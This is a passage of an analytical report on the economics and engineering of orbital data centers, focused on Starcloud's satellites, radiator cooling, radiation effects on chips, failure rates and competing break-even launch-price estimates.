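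Cheap energy is a weak selling point for orbital data centers. Starcloud's target of about five cents per kWh is slightly above the wholesale price in its white paper. For orbit to be cheaper, most of the saving must come from the building, the cooling and the rest of the power system. A customer in a hurry would pay more for orbit, but only if Starcloud could deliver sooner than a gas plant or a solar farm.

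### Whether a shortage would favor orbit

A slow grid helps everyone who can supply power without it. Levitt and Giuffre, analysts at S&P Global, expect customers to pay a premium for strategies that "quickly provide power independent of the grid". Starcloud's satellites would do so, but nobody can yet buy them in quantity. Makers of turbines, engines, solar panels and batteries can take orders now, as can developers with sites in Texas, where SemiAnalysis says it is easier to get permits for on-site gas. These companies will get the most impatient customers first, and Starcloud will have a chance at the demand they cannot meet.

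That could still be a lot of business for a startup, which needs only a tiny share of the market, but relieving the shortage would take much more capacity. Smith and colleagues' forecast implies that average demand from American data centers will grow by nearly 9 GW a year. Starcloud expects each Starship launch to add about 10 MW, so meeting a tenth of one year's growth would take nearly 90 launches.

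Local opposition is the problem that orbital data centers can best avoid. In November 2026, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Arshad, and a survey that summer found that 61% of American adults opposed new ones in their area. By May, legislators and local officials had proposed at least 18 state bills and 86 local moratoriums, according to ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*. The bill and moratorium counts come from Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power systems and benefits when developers worry about the grid.

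A private gas plant does not reduce neighbors' opposition to a data center and, judging by Memphis, can increase it. Satellites need federal licenses, but they have no neighbors to object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills. If hostility to data centers keeps growing, orbit will have an advantage that better turbines and batteries cannot remove.

For now, a developer who loses a local vote can try another county, state or country. Opposition would have to close off most of the good sites before it pushed much computing into space. Statewide bans would be a much stronger sign that this was happening than the local votes so far, especially in states such as Texas that have welcomed data centers.

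Chip supply may limit AI computing more than electricity does. Analysts at the market research firm IDC told Smith and colleagues that a shortage of dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits, was holding back the market. In November 2026, Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, listed in *Our latest work*, still described demand as exceeding supply. Forethought thinks chip production, rather than launch capacity, may be the main limit by the time Starship can carry data centers in large numbers. A shortage of the fast memory packaged with AI chips would also limit supply, because manufacturers cannot ship the chips without it.

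Chips can be scarce across the country while power is scarce at particular sites. Putting data centers in orbit can only help with the power shortage. Starcloud's satellites need the same chips and memory as data centers on the ground, and its customers would be bidding for them against everyone else. A company that cannot get enough chips will want to put the ones it has where they can start work soonest and where technicians can replace those that fail, which for at least the next few years means on Earth.

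## Whether satellites can run and cool data-center chips

A company with scarce chips will send them to orbit only if they work about as well there as on the ground. The satellite has to power, cool and protect them for about five years without a technician. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that heat takes up about 70% of Starcloud's engineering time and chip reliability the other 30%.

### From sunlight to heat

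Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to every square meter that faces the Sun. Cheap silicon solar cells like Starlink's turn about a fifth of that into electricity, and converters and wiring lose some of it before it reaches the chips. Radiation wears out the cells, so a satellite has to launch with more panel area than it needs at first. Forethought assumes cheap cells lose 8% of their output each year, which leaves 66% after five years. Johnston expects a loss of only a few percent a year.

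Allowing for these losses, Turyshev calculated that 1 MW of computing would need 5,640 square meters of solar panels. At that rate, the 200 kW Starcloud-3 would need about 1,130 square meters, or a little over four tennis courts. The panels would catch about 1.5 MW of sunlight to deliver 200 kW to the chips.

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. On the ground, air or water carries the heat away. A satellite has no surrounding air or water, so it can get rid of heat only by emitting infrared light. While its chips run at full load, Starcloud-3 must therefore radiate 200 kW, plus whatever its pumps and other equipment use.

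A liquid would carry the heat from the chips to the radiator. If the liquid were water and warmed by 10°C as it passed the chips, the pump would have to move almost five liters a second. A smaller temperature rise would keep the chips cooler but require a faster flow, and pumping power rises more steeply than the flow rate.

### How large the radiator has to be

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

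P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the power in watts, and A is the radiating area in square meters. The emissivity, ε, is a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the surface radiates relative to a perfect emitter. The Stefan-Boltzmann constant, σ, is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273).

Forethought's model uses white paint with an emissivity of 0.92. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so at 20°C each square meter of panel emits about 770 watts. The panel also absorbs some sunlight and some heat from Earth, which reduces the amount of heat it can remove from the chips:

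Net heat removed = 2εσT⁴ − absorbed sunlight − absorbed heat from Earth

Forethought put the absorbed heat at 137 watts per square meter, leaving 633 watts of useful cooling, but its formula contains two mistakes. It assumes the white paint reflects 91% of Earth's infrared, as it does with sunlight. A surface absorbs infrared about as well as it emits it, so the panel actually absorbs 92% of the infrared that reaches it. The formula also counts Earth's heat on only one of the panel's two faces. Correcting both mistakes raises the absorbed heat to about 248 watts per square meter: 123 from direct sunlight, 18 from sunlight that Earth reflects and 107 from Earth's infrared. The useful cooling at 20°C falls to 522 watts.

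Higher temperatures help a great deal because emission rises with the fourth power of temperature, while absorbed heat stays the same. The areas below are for a satellite that gives off exactly 200 kW.

| Radiator temperature | Emitted per m² of panel | Net of absorbed heat | Panel area for 200 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 770 W | 522 W | 383 m² |
| 40°C | 1,003 W | 755 W | 265 m² |
| 60°C | 1,285 W | 1,037 W | 193 m² |
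| 100°C | 2,023 W | 1,775 W | 113 m² |

Turyshev's separate estimate is in the same range, at 2,500 square meters of radiating surface per megawatt, or 500 square meters for Starcloud-3. His formula counts only one side of the panel, so Starcloud-3 would need about 250 square meters of panel if it radiated from both sides.

The radiator would therefore be large, but only about a quarter to a third the size of the solar array at ordinary coolant temperatures. Starcloud could make it smaller by keeping it edge-on to the Sun, which would avoid most of the 123 watts of direct sunlight. This is easier in a dawn-dusk orbit because the Sun stays to one side. But the solar array is warmer than Earth and would heat any radiator that faced it.

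### Making the radiator hotter

Modern AI chips automatically slow down at around 83 to 85°C, and the coolant has to be 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip, so Forethought puts the practical ceiling on coolant temperature at 40 to 60°C. Running the chips hotter would shrink the radiator, but Johnston acknowledges that it would also shorten their lives.

He suggested using a heat pump, which moves heat from a cooler place to a hotter one, as a refrigerator does. It could take heat from liquid at 60°C (333 K) and deliver it to a radiator at 100°C (373 K). The radiator would then emit 57% more heat per square meter, since (373/333)⁴ is about 1.57. The heat it absorbs would not change, so its useful cooling, which is the heat emitted minus the heat absorbed, would rise by 71%.

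The heat pump needs electricity, though. To lift 200 kW of heat from 60°C to 100°C, even a perfect one would need 24 kW. A real one might need twice that, and those 48 kW would also become heat. The radiator would then have to remove 248 kW and would measure about 140 square meters, compared with 193 without the heat pump.

Whether a heat pump is worthwhile depends on how much the radiator and solar panels weigh. Forethought's lighter radiator design weighs 2.4 kilograms per square meter with its plumbing, so making the radiator 53 square meters smaller would save about 130 kilograms. Forethought's lightest solar array weighs 8.4 kilograms for each kilowatt it can still deliver after five years, so the extra 48 kW to run the pump would add about 400 kilograms. With these components, even a perfect heat pump would make the satellite heavier, before counting the weight of the pump itself.

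A heat pump would begin to save weight if the radiator weighed more than about 7.6 kilograms per square meter, and Turyshev's range for radiators that can survive punctures goes up to 10. Forethought considered heat pumps probably not worth the trouble. If Starcloud uses them, it may be because its radiators turned out heavier than it hoped.

### What the radiator weighs

Engineers compare radiators by how many watts of heat they remove per kilogram. The International Space Station's radiators, designed in the 1990s, remove about 13 watts per kilogram (W/kg). At that rate, the radiator for one Starcloud-3 would weigh five times as much as the whole satellite is supposed to. Forethought estimated that carbon-fiber panels could reach about 175 W/kg at 20°C and 360 W/kg at 40°C. Correcting the value it used for absorbed heat lowers those figures to about 145 and 315 W/kg.

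| Radiator | Heat removed per kilogram | Weight for 200 kW | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station | 13 W/kg | 15.4 tonnes | In use in orbit |
| NASA carbon composite | About 90 W/kg | 2.2 tonnes | Ground tests |
| Forethought, 20°C, corrected | About 145 W/kg | 1.4 tonnes | Calculation |
| Forethought, 40°C, corrected | About 315 W/kg | 0.6 tonnes | Calculation |

Part of the improvement over the Space Station's radiators is almost certain. Ammonia leaves those radiators at about −40°C, and a panel at 20 to 40°C emits 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat. The rest requires a radiator four to eight times lighter for the same area, and nobody has flown one like that at this size. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center has built and tested suitable carbon panels on the ground. Forethought extrapolated its figure of 90 W/kg for a complete system from those tests.

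Small pieces of debris and natural dust could puncture the radiator. A hole in a coolant pipe could drain the loop and shut down the satellite, while a hole in a solar panel only slightly reduces its power. The chance of a puncture grows with the radiator's area and its time in orbit. If one radiator panel had a 10% chance of being hit during its life, a radiator made of ten would have a 65% chance of at least one hit. Engineers can divide the radiator into sections and shut off any that leak, but the extra valves, sensors and pipes add weight.

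Starcloud-3 has very little weight to spare. A solar array like the one on SpaceX's newest Starlink satellites would weigh about 3.5 tonnes to supply 200 kW after five years at Forethought's rate of wear, more than the planned weight of the entire satellite. Forethought's stripped-down array would weigh 1.7 tonnes. With the lightest radiator in the table, this leaves about 0.7 tonnes for the computers, structure, thrusters, laser links and shielding. Turyshev's figures for such equipment, scaled to 200 kW, start at 1.4 tonnes. If the solar cells lost only 3% of their output a year, the stripped-down array would weigh 1.3 tonnes and the satellite would still be too heavy.

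The satellites in both independent models are much heavier than Starcloud's target of 15 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev expects 34 to 59, and Forethought's estimates of the radiator's share of the total imply about 35 to 44. The difference matters because Starcloud pays for launch by the kilogram. At 35 kilograms per kilowatt, a three-tonne satellite would supply about 86 kW. Starcloud may have a lighter design than either model assumed, but it has not published one in enough detail for outsiders to check.

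### What Starcloud-1 showed

Starcloud's first satellite did not test this kind of cooling, because its heat-absorbing material lets the H100 run only in bursts. Johnston described the setup as a way to prove the hardware worked.

Starcloud used the satellite to train NanoGPT, a very small language model from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The training text was the complete works of Shakespeare, according to The Next Web. The satellite also ran a Google model. Starcloud calls it a version of Gemini, Google's main family of models, but Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* identifies it as Gemma, a family of smaller models that people can run on their own hardware. By March 2026 the satellite was also processing data from Capella Space's radar satellites, its first commercial use.

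The satellite carried five Nvidia processors, and one of them, an A6000, failed during launch. Five processors are too few to give a useful failure rate, but the loss shows that launch vibration can destroy a chip. When Johnston spoke to Sequoia Capital, the H100 had not yet had a fault that required a restart. He was more concerned about the power delivery and the solid-state drives.

The H100 had then been in orbit for about four months at most, and had not been running continuously. A chip with a 50% chance of failing within a year would have a 79% chance of surviving four months, so the H100's survival is weak evidence of how it will fare over the next five years.

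Starcloud-2 will be the first real test of the cooling system, in which liquid flows past the chips to a large radiator that unfolds in space. Because the launch slipped to 2027, investors in the August round had no more evidence from orbit about the radiator than those in March. Johnston called the step from Starcloud-2 to Starcloud-3 fairly simple, a matter of scaling up. But Starcloud-3 will give off 25 times as much heat and has to weigh about a quarter as much per kilowatt.

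### Radiation and bit flips

Radiation in orbit damages chips in two ways. It slowly builds up electric charge in their insulating layers until the chips stop working properly. A single fast particle can also cause an immediate fault, often a bit flip, in which a stored 0 changes to a 1 or the reverse.

Satellite builders traditionally use radiation-hardened chips, and Starlink still uses some. But these chips are expensive and several generations behind the best commercial ones, and *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for affordable AI computing. Starcloud and its rivals therefore have to use ordinary chips, with shielding and software to deal with the errors radiation causes.

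The best published evidence comes from Google. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which one of the company's Trillium AI chips ran tests and AI models in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The researchers estimated that a chip with shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum would receive about 150 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year in the kind of orbit Starcloud wants, or 750 over five years. The chip's memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, and nothing had failed permanently when the test ended at 15,000. Damage from accumulated radiation therefore looks manageable, at least for this chip.

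Temporary faults were more common. The chip produced a silent error, a wrong result with no warning, about once every 17 rads, which would be about nine times a year in orbit. If a 200 kW satellite carried 100 such chips, it would have more than two silent errors a day. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimated that a chip answering one request a second would make an error in roughly one of every three million requests, which they considered probably acceptable for inference. They said training needed more study, because an error can persist in the model.

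Memory faults that the chip detected but could not correct occurred about once every 44 rads, equivalent to 3.4 times a year in orbit. That is at least 30 times the 0.01 to 0.1 a year that Forethought estimated for a similar Nvidia chip. The computer that controlled the Google chip also crashed, at a rate equivalent to about once every 17 months in orbit. A satellite can restart a crashed computer without human help, so these faults would reduce its working time but not permanently disable it.

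Johnston argues that AI tolerates bit flips well because its output is already partly random. A chatbot asked twice for a poem will write two different poems of the same quality, so a small calculation error rarely matters. This reasoning is sound for poetry, but customers who want correct code or reliable business records will be less tolerant of errors. A flip can also corrupt the operating system, a stored file or the software that assigns work to the chips. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) therefore recommends several layers of protection, including error-correcting memory, repeated calculations for critical work and checks on the results.

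Starcloud has run two rounds of its own radiation tests with protons in Knoxville, Tennessee, and one with heavier particles at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The accelerators can deliver five years' worth of radiation in 24 hours. Heavier particles deposit much more energy at one spot and can cause a short circuit that burns out a chip, a failure that Google's proton test was less likely to reveal. Starcloud has not published the results, and Johnston described some of them as core intellectual property.

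The radiation dose depends heavily on altitude. At 800 kilometers, Forethought estimates 1,000 to 2,000 rads a year even behind 10 millimeters of aluminum, so a chip like Google's could have memory problems within two years. More shielding would help, and Forethought considers it cheap compared with the chips. But the 20-millimeter shell it gives as an example would weigh about 400 kilograms, which Starcloud-3 could hardly carry.

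Starcloud will also have to repeat these tests for newer chips. Chips became less sensitive to single particles as their circuits shrank, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say this stopped with the latest generations. According to The Next Web, the Nvidia module that Starcloud hopes to fly in late 2028 did not exist in August, and engineers were still working out where to put the shielding and how to protect the hardware during launch. In December, Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). Nvidia's involvement makes suitable hardware more likely, but SpaceX, Starcloud's largest competitor, will have it too.

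### Failures that nobody can repair

Chips also fail on Earth. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days in a cluster of 16,384 H100s, and Forethought used Meta's data to estimate that about 9% of chips fail each year. On the ground, a technician replaces the broken part, and the building, power supply and cooling stay in use. Starcloud plans no repairs for at least its first few generations of satellites and will duplicate the critical systems instead. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also call spare hardware the simplest solution.

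At a failure rate of 9% a year, a satellite would lose about 38% of its chips within five years. Forethought therefore added 38% to the cost of everything except the chips, such as solar panels, radiators and launch. It did not add to the chip cost, because an operator on Earth would have to buy replacement chips too. The 38% is probably too high, since most of the chips that fail will have worked for some time first. Averaged over five years, the satellite would lose about 20% of its computing, which an operator could make up for with about 25% more satellites.

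Even so, the penalty is large compared with the cost of electricity. In Forethought's middle scenario, the 38% comes to about $2.6 million per megawatt, and 25% would be about $1.7 million. A megawatt of electricity for five years costs about $2 million at the wholesale price in Starcloud's white paper. An orbital operator could therefore lose most or all of what it saves from free sunlight, even if its chips were as reliable as chips on Earth.

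Lower reliability in orbit would also waste chips. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that it was very important for chips not to fail more often in space, because they are one of the largest costs. Forethought prices computing hardware at $25.6 million per megawatt, so losing another 10% of its working time would waste about $2.6 million per megawatt, which is more than the wholesale electricity bill.

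That is a much bigger change than a failure rate 10% higher than Earth's. If 9.9% of chips failed each year instead of 9%, the operator would waste only about $0.5 million more per megawatt. The failure rate would have to reach about 13% a year to cancel a $2 million saving on electricity. For a customer who pays ten cents per kWh on the ground, and so could save up to $4.4 million, it would have to reach nearly 19%. The real thresholds would be lower, because these treat electricity in orbit as free and ignore the panels and radiators that failed chips leave idle.

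Nobody yet knows whether the chips' failure rate will be above or below these thresholds. An operator would need to run a few hundred chips in orbit for a year to tell a 9% failure rate from a 13% one with reasonable confidence. The two Starcloud-2 satellites, with 16 kW between them, will carry far too few, so Starcloud is unlikely to have that evidence before Starcloud-3 flies, in 2028 or later.

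## At what launch price orbit becomes cheaper

Even with reliable chips, a satellite has to compete on cost with a data center on the ground. Both need the same chips, which are the largest expense, so the comparison depends on the other costs. On Earth, an operator pays for a building with power and cooling equipment, and then for electricity. In orbit, it pays for a satellite and a launch, after which electricity is free. The break-even launch price is the price per kilogram at which the total costs are equal.

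Johnston puts the break-even launch price at about $500 per kilogram. Other published figures range from $50 to $1,000, largely because the people who calculated them were comparing different things.

### Starcloud's claims

Johnston got his $500 figure by comparing the cost of launch with the cost of land, batteries and panels for a solar project on Earth. He told Sequoia Capital that the rising price of land with permits was pushing the figure closer to $1,000. The outline of his MCJ podcast interview, *AI Hits a Power Wall. Starcloud Launches Data Centers Into Orbit*, also calls $500 the break-even for space-based solar power. But he told McKinsey that $500 was roughly where computing in orbit becomes competitive. That is a harder test, because a satellite also has to carry radiators, computers and a structure to hold them.

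Johnston claims two savings to weigh against the cost of launch. The smaller is electricity, which he put at three cents per kWh in orbit and eight cents on Earth. Three cents is the price in one of Starcloud's letters of intent, which are usually non-binding. He said energy in orbit would eventually cost much less than half a cent per kWh, including launch.

The larger saving is on infrastructure. Johnston put infrastructure costs at $15 million to $20 million per megawatt on Earth and less than $5 million in orbit, where a data center needs no chillers, cooling towers or backup batteries. He gave McKinsey a lower range for Earth, $12 million to $15 million. The $5 million cannot include launch at $500 per kilogram, since launching Starcloud-3 at that price would cost $7.5 million per megawatt. It must be the cost of the satellite without its chips, which implies that each three-tonne Starcloud-3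 would cost $1 million before chips and launch.

Forethought estimates that a panel produces three to five times as much energy in orbit as at a good site on Earth, while his best-known claim is that it produces eight times as much. The extra output also matters less than it seems, because even free panels in orbit would save at most $2,975 for each kilowatt of constant supply. That is what the panels cost in Forethought's estimate for a solar plant on Earth with gas backup, which totals $5,590. Without gas backup, the total is $20,307, of which batteries cost $14,000. Orbit's main advantage over such a plant is constant sunlight, which leaves almost no energy to store.

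### The white paper's cost table

In 2024 Starcloud's founders claimed a far bigger advantage. Feilden and colleagues estimated the cost of running a 40 MW cluster for ten years, leaving out anything they expected to cost about the same in orbit as on Earth.

| Cost over ten years | Earth | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $140 million, at 4 cents per kWh | $2 million, for the solar array |
| Launch | None | $5 million |
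| Power for cooling | $7 million | None listed |
| Backup power supply | $20 million | None |
| Radiation shielding | None | $1.2 million |
| Total | $167 million | $8.2 million |

In the white paper, orbit was about 20 times cheaper, mainly because the satellite was assumed to be so light. Putting 40 MW into one 100-tonne launch means 2.5 kilograms per kilowatt, a sixth of what Starcloud now plans for Starcloud-3. The white paper also priced the solar array at three cents per watt, which buys only bare cells. Forethought estimates that a finished array, with its structure and wiring, would cost 47 to 75 cents per watt.

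At a launch price of $500 per kilogram, orbit would cost more than Earth if the satellites had Starcloud-3's mass and lifespan. At 15 kilograms per kilowatt, 40 MW of satellites would weigh 600 tonnes. They would last five years, so ten years of service would take 1,200 tonnes, and launch alone would cost $600 million. To match the $167 million on Earth, launch would have to cost about $136 per kilogram, even if the solar arrays still cost what the white paper assumes.

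Starcloud's argument has also shifted from cheap energy to cheap construction. The founders originally assumed that the satellite's body would cost about as much as the building, so energy made up 84% of the cost on Earth. On Johnston's 2026 figures, infrastructure accounts for about three-quarters or more of the saving over five years.

### A worked example

Starcloud has not published the calculation behind its $500 figure. The one below is independent arithmetic, using numbers that Johnston has given in public. It counts every cost per kilowatt of computing over the five years that a satellite should last:

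Break-even launch price = (infrastructure on Earth + electricity on Earth − cost of the satellite) ÷ mass per kilowatt

At Starcloud-3's planned 15 kilograms per kilowatt, launch at $500 per kilogram would cost $7,500 per kilowatt. If the satellite ran constantly for five years (43,800 hours), launch would add 17 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour.

That is hard to reconcile with the price of about five cents per kWh that The Next Web reported for Starcloud-3 at the same launch price. At five cents per kWh, a satellite would have to run for 17 years to earn back the cost of its launch. The five cents may be only an energy charge, with customers paying separately to use the satellite. If so, it should not be compared with an electricity price on Earth as though it were the full cost.

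At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, supplying one kilowatt continuously for five years costs $3,504. If the satellite cost as much as the building, as assumed in the white paper, electricity would be the only saving. At 15 kilograms per kilowatt, the break-even launch price would be $234 per kilogram, less than half of Johnston's figure.

Infrastructure costs $15,000 to $20,000 per kilowatt on Earth and $5,000 in orbit, so orbit saves another $10,000 to $15,000 per kilowatt. Counting the full saving raises the break-even launch price to between $900 and $1,230 per kilogram, which makes Johnston's $500 look cautious.

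But the building outlasts the satellite. If it lasts 15 years, it can house three generations of chips, while the orbital operator has to buy and launch three satellites. At a launch price of $500 per kilogram, each megawatt in orbit costs $12.5 million for five years and $37.5 million for 15. On Earth, a megawatt would cost $25.5 million to $30.5 million for 15 years, including $10.5 million for electricity. Orbit breaks even over that period only if the launch price falls to between $234 and $345 per kilogram. With the lower infrastructure costs that Johnston gave McKinsey, the range is $167 to $234.

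The $500 claim therefore depends heavily on how long a data center on Earth stays useful. On these numbers, it holds if the building and its equipment last no more than about 8 to 11 years, while Forethought assumes 20. Their useful life could be that short, because newer chips often need more power and cooling in the same space, and refitting a building is expensive.

Longer-lived satellites would help Starcloud even more. Johnston said the satellites might run past the planned five or six years, since their energy costs nothing after launch. If they lasted ten years, the break-even launch price would rise to between $800 and $1,020 per kilogram. But Forethought expects new chips to do five to ten times as much work per watt every few years, so a ten-year-old satellite would earn little, even if most of its chips still worked.

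### What the example leaves out

The calculation so far ignores the cost of capital, which can lower or raise the break-even launch price. A satellite operator pays for launch at the start, while a data center operator on Earth pays for electricity as it is used. If both have to earn 10% a year on their investment, the break-even price based on electricity alone falls from $234 to $177 per kilogram. But a building also ties up money, and for longer than a satellite does, so with infrastructure included, the same 10% raises the break-even range from $234–$345 to $342–$508 per kilogram.

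Johnston's $500 is low enough at the top of that range. However, a startup's satellites are a riskier investment than a building with a long lease, so investors will probably want a higher return on them. If they wanted 15% on the satellites and 8% on the building, the range would fall back to $215–$345.

Mass matters more than any of this. Turyshev used 40 kilograms per kilowatt as a representative figure, which cuts every result by almost two-thirds.

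| Savings counted | Break-even at 15 kg/kW | Break-even at 40 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at 8 cents per kWh | $234/kg | $88/kg |
| Electricity and the full infrastructure saving | $900–$1,230/kg | $338–$463/kg |
| The same, with the building spread over 15 years | $234–$345/kg | $88–$129/kg |
| The same, with a 10% return on both investments | $342–$508/kg | $128–$191/kg |

The right-hand column is generous to Starcloud, because it assumes that the heavier satellite still costs $5 million per megawatt to build.

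The $234 result also leaves out some smaller factors. Data centers on Earth use 9% to 40% more electricity than their computers do, mostly for cooling, according to figures that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite. Counting that extra electricity would raise the result to between $255 and $327. Counting idle chips would lower it. A data center that uses its chips 80% of the time saves only 80% as much electricity by moving to orbit, which would reduce the $234 to $187.

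An orbital data center also needs spare capacity to cover failed chips. If an operator had to launch 25% more satellites, the $234–$345 range would fall to $120–$209. The example leaves out staff, repairs and taxes for data centers on Earth, and insurance, flight control and ground links for those in orbit. Starcloud may have to pay for rockets years before it uses them. Johnston said in August that securing launch capacity had become one of the company's biggest costs, according to The Next Web.

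### Google's $200

The $200 figure comes from Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' paper for Project Suncatcher, Google's plan to run its AI chips on clusters of satellites. They compared the yearly cost of launching a satellite's power supply with a data center's yearly electricity bill. A recent Starlink satellite weighs 575 kilograms, and they estimated from its panels that it generates 28 kW. Launching it at $200 per kilogram would cost about $810 per kilowatt per year, spread over five years. American data centers pay $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year for electricity, so they call the two costs roughly comparable.

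The comparison is rough. The $810 works out at about nine cents per kWh, more than the eight cents Johnston assumed for Earth. By the paper's method, launch would cost the same as the cheapest electricity at about $140 per kilogram and the same as the most expensive at about $740. The $200 was already a popular target for launch prices rather than a result of this comparison, and the researchers thought rockets might reach it by about 2035.

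Using Starlink satellites as the model also understates the launch cost per kilowatt of an orbital data center. They carry no racks of AI chips or radiators to cool them, and 28 kW is what their panels produce in full sunlight, before any wear. Other satellites in the paper weighed much more per kilowatt, and launching a OneWeb internet satellite would cost $7,500 per kilowatt per year. At Turyshev's 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launch would cost $1,600 per kilowatt per year, or 18 cents per kWh.

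The researchers did not count the cost of building the satellite and stressed that theirs was not a full economic analysis. Their number shows only that, at $200 per kilogram, launch would no longer be far more expensive than electricity. Tim Harper's *The $200/kg Threshold* points out that people sometimes repeat the number as though it proved that orbit would be cheaper.

### Forethought's three answers

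Forethought published three break-even prices, and the differences between them show how much the choice of comparison matters.

Its highest break-even price, $250 per kilogram, comes from comparing power supplies. A solar array like Starlink's would weigh 17.6 kilograms and cost $1,198 for each kilowatt it could still supply after five years. The solar plant on Earth with gas backup costs $5,590 per kilowatt. Dividing the difference in cost by the array's mass gives $250 per kilogram. The same calculation gives about $570 with Forethought's lighter array. Against a solar plant that relies entirely on batteries, the heavier array breaks even at nearly $1,090.

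Johnston's range of $500 to $1,000 fits these results, and he may well have done a similar calculation. The calculation is reasonable as a comparison of power supplies, but it leaves out the weight of everything that uses the power.

Forethought's estimate also has the same problem with lifespans as the worked example. It charges the whole cost of the power plant on Earth against five years of use, although solar panels and gas turbines last much longer. If the plant ran for 20 years and its batteries were replaced once, the break-even launch price would fall from $250 to about $40 per kilogram with the Starlink-type array, and from $570 to about $135 with the lighter array.

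The lowest figure, $50, is the launch price at which solar power in orbit would be cheaper than every current source of electricity on Earth. Forethought expected orbital solar power to cost between 2.5 and 4.5 cents per kWh by then. The comparison is unfavorable to orbit in one respect, because it uses the cost of electricity at the power plant. That excludes the backup that wind and solar, the cheapest sources on Earth, would need to run a data center around the clock.

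Forethought estimated that a complete data center becomes cheaper in orbit than on Earth at a launch price of about $100 per kilogram. This is the most useful of the three estimates because it includes the satellite, its launch, the chips and spare capacity for chips that fail. It also spreads the cost of buildings on Earth over 20 years. For 1 GW over five years, Forethought estimated that a data center on the grid would cost $37.6 billion, while one in orbit would cost $48.2 billion with launch at $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50.

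In the cheaper of those three orbital cases, Forethought assumed lighter satellites as well as lower launch prices. The radiators' share of the mass implies about 44 kilograms per kilowatt in the $250 case and 35 in the $100 case. Those masses can be used to estimate a rough break-even launch price for each design against Forethought's three kinds of data center on Earth.

| Data center on Earth | Cost for 1 GW over five years | Break-even, 44 kg/kW satellite | Break-even, 35 kg/kW satellite |
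|---|---|---|---|
| Own solar power with gas backup | $36.8 billion | About $60/kg | About $135/kg |
| Grid connection | $37.6 billion | About $75/kg | About $155/kg |
| Own solar power with batteries only | $42.5 billion | About $155/kg | About $255/kg |

The bottom row would apply if Starcloud's customers could get neither a grid connection nor a gas turbine. Even then, launch would have to cost about half of Johnston's $500. Forethought's allowance for failed chips is probably too high, and a lower one would raise the grid figure for the lighter satellite to about $180.

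The same totals partly support Starcloud's construction costs. Excluding launch, chips and spare capacity, they come to roughly $3.3 million to $5.4 million per megawatt, close to Starcloud's target of under $5 million. Forethought found Starcloud's published estimates too optimistic overall, but it was describing the older design, a single large structure. The biggest remaining disagreement is about mass. Starcloud expects its satellites to weigh less than half as much per kilowatt as Forethought estimates.

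### Turyshev's allowance for launch and construction

Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, started with what a data center's infrastructure costs on Earth and asked how much that would leave for a satellite. His test is:

(launch price + construction cost per kilogram) × mass per kilowatt + ground links + operations ≤ infrastructure cost on Earth

Infrastructure on Earth costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, depending on the region, the cooling and the amount of backup equipment. Dividing by his 40 kilograms per kilowatt gives a break-even launch price of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. At $20,000 per kilowatt, in the middle of his range, the break-even price is $500 per kilogram.

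Turyshev's $500 per kilogram has to cover building the satellite as well as launching it, so it supports Johnston less than it seems to. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, Starcloud's $5 million per megawatt comes to $125 per kilogram, which would leave $375 for launch. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links and operations lowers that by another $25.

Turyshev then adjusted for satellites that fail early. If each satellite has a chance λ of being lost each year and is meant to last T years, the cost of the computing it delivers rises by a factor of λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT)). A 10% yearly chance of loss over five years gives a factor of 1.27, which reduces the $500 allowance to $394. If chips on Earth also improve by 20% a year while those in orbit stay the same, the factor becomes 1.93 and the allowance falls to $259. This second adjustment is too harsh on orbit because chips installed on Earth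 also go out of date, although an operator there can replace them without buying a new building.

His basic test also leaves out the electricity that orbit saves, which makes orbit look worse, and charges the building's whole cost against one satellite, which makes orbit look much better. Adding electricity at eight cents and spreading the building's cost over 15 years lowers the allowance from $250–$1,000 to about $170–$420. After paying Starcloud's construction cost, an operator would have $45 to $295 per kilogram left for launch.

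Turyshev concluded that orbit is not a general replacement for data centers on Earth, and could compete only if satellites are light and long-lived, launch is very cheap, and the work needs little data sent to or from the ground.

### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | Costs counted on Earth | Costs counted in orbit | Mass per kilowatt | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | Electricity | Launch | About 20 kg | Roughly $200/kg |
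| Forethought, power supply | Off-grid solar plant with gas backup | Solar array and its launch | 17.6 kg, array only | $250/kg |
| Forethought, cheapest power | Electricity at the power plant | Solar array and its launch | 8.4–17.6 kg, array only | $50/kg |
| Forethought, whole data center | All costs | All costs, with spare capacity | About 35 kg | About $100/kg |
| Turyshev | Infrastructure, without electricity | Launch and construction | 40 kg | $250–$1,000/kg for both together |

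The higher break-even prices come from comparing only power supplies, or from comparing the full cost of a long-lived building or power plant with that of one short-lived satellite. Among the published estimates, only Forethought's whole-data-center figure avoids both problems, and it is a fifth of Johnston's. The worked example supports a higher price only if the satellite meets Starcloud's target mass. With the masses that independent engineers expect and the building's cost spread over its life, most results fall between about $60 and $200 per kilogram.

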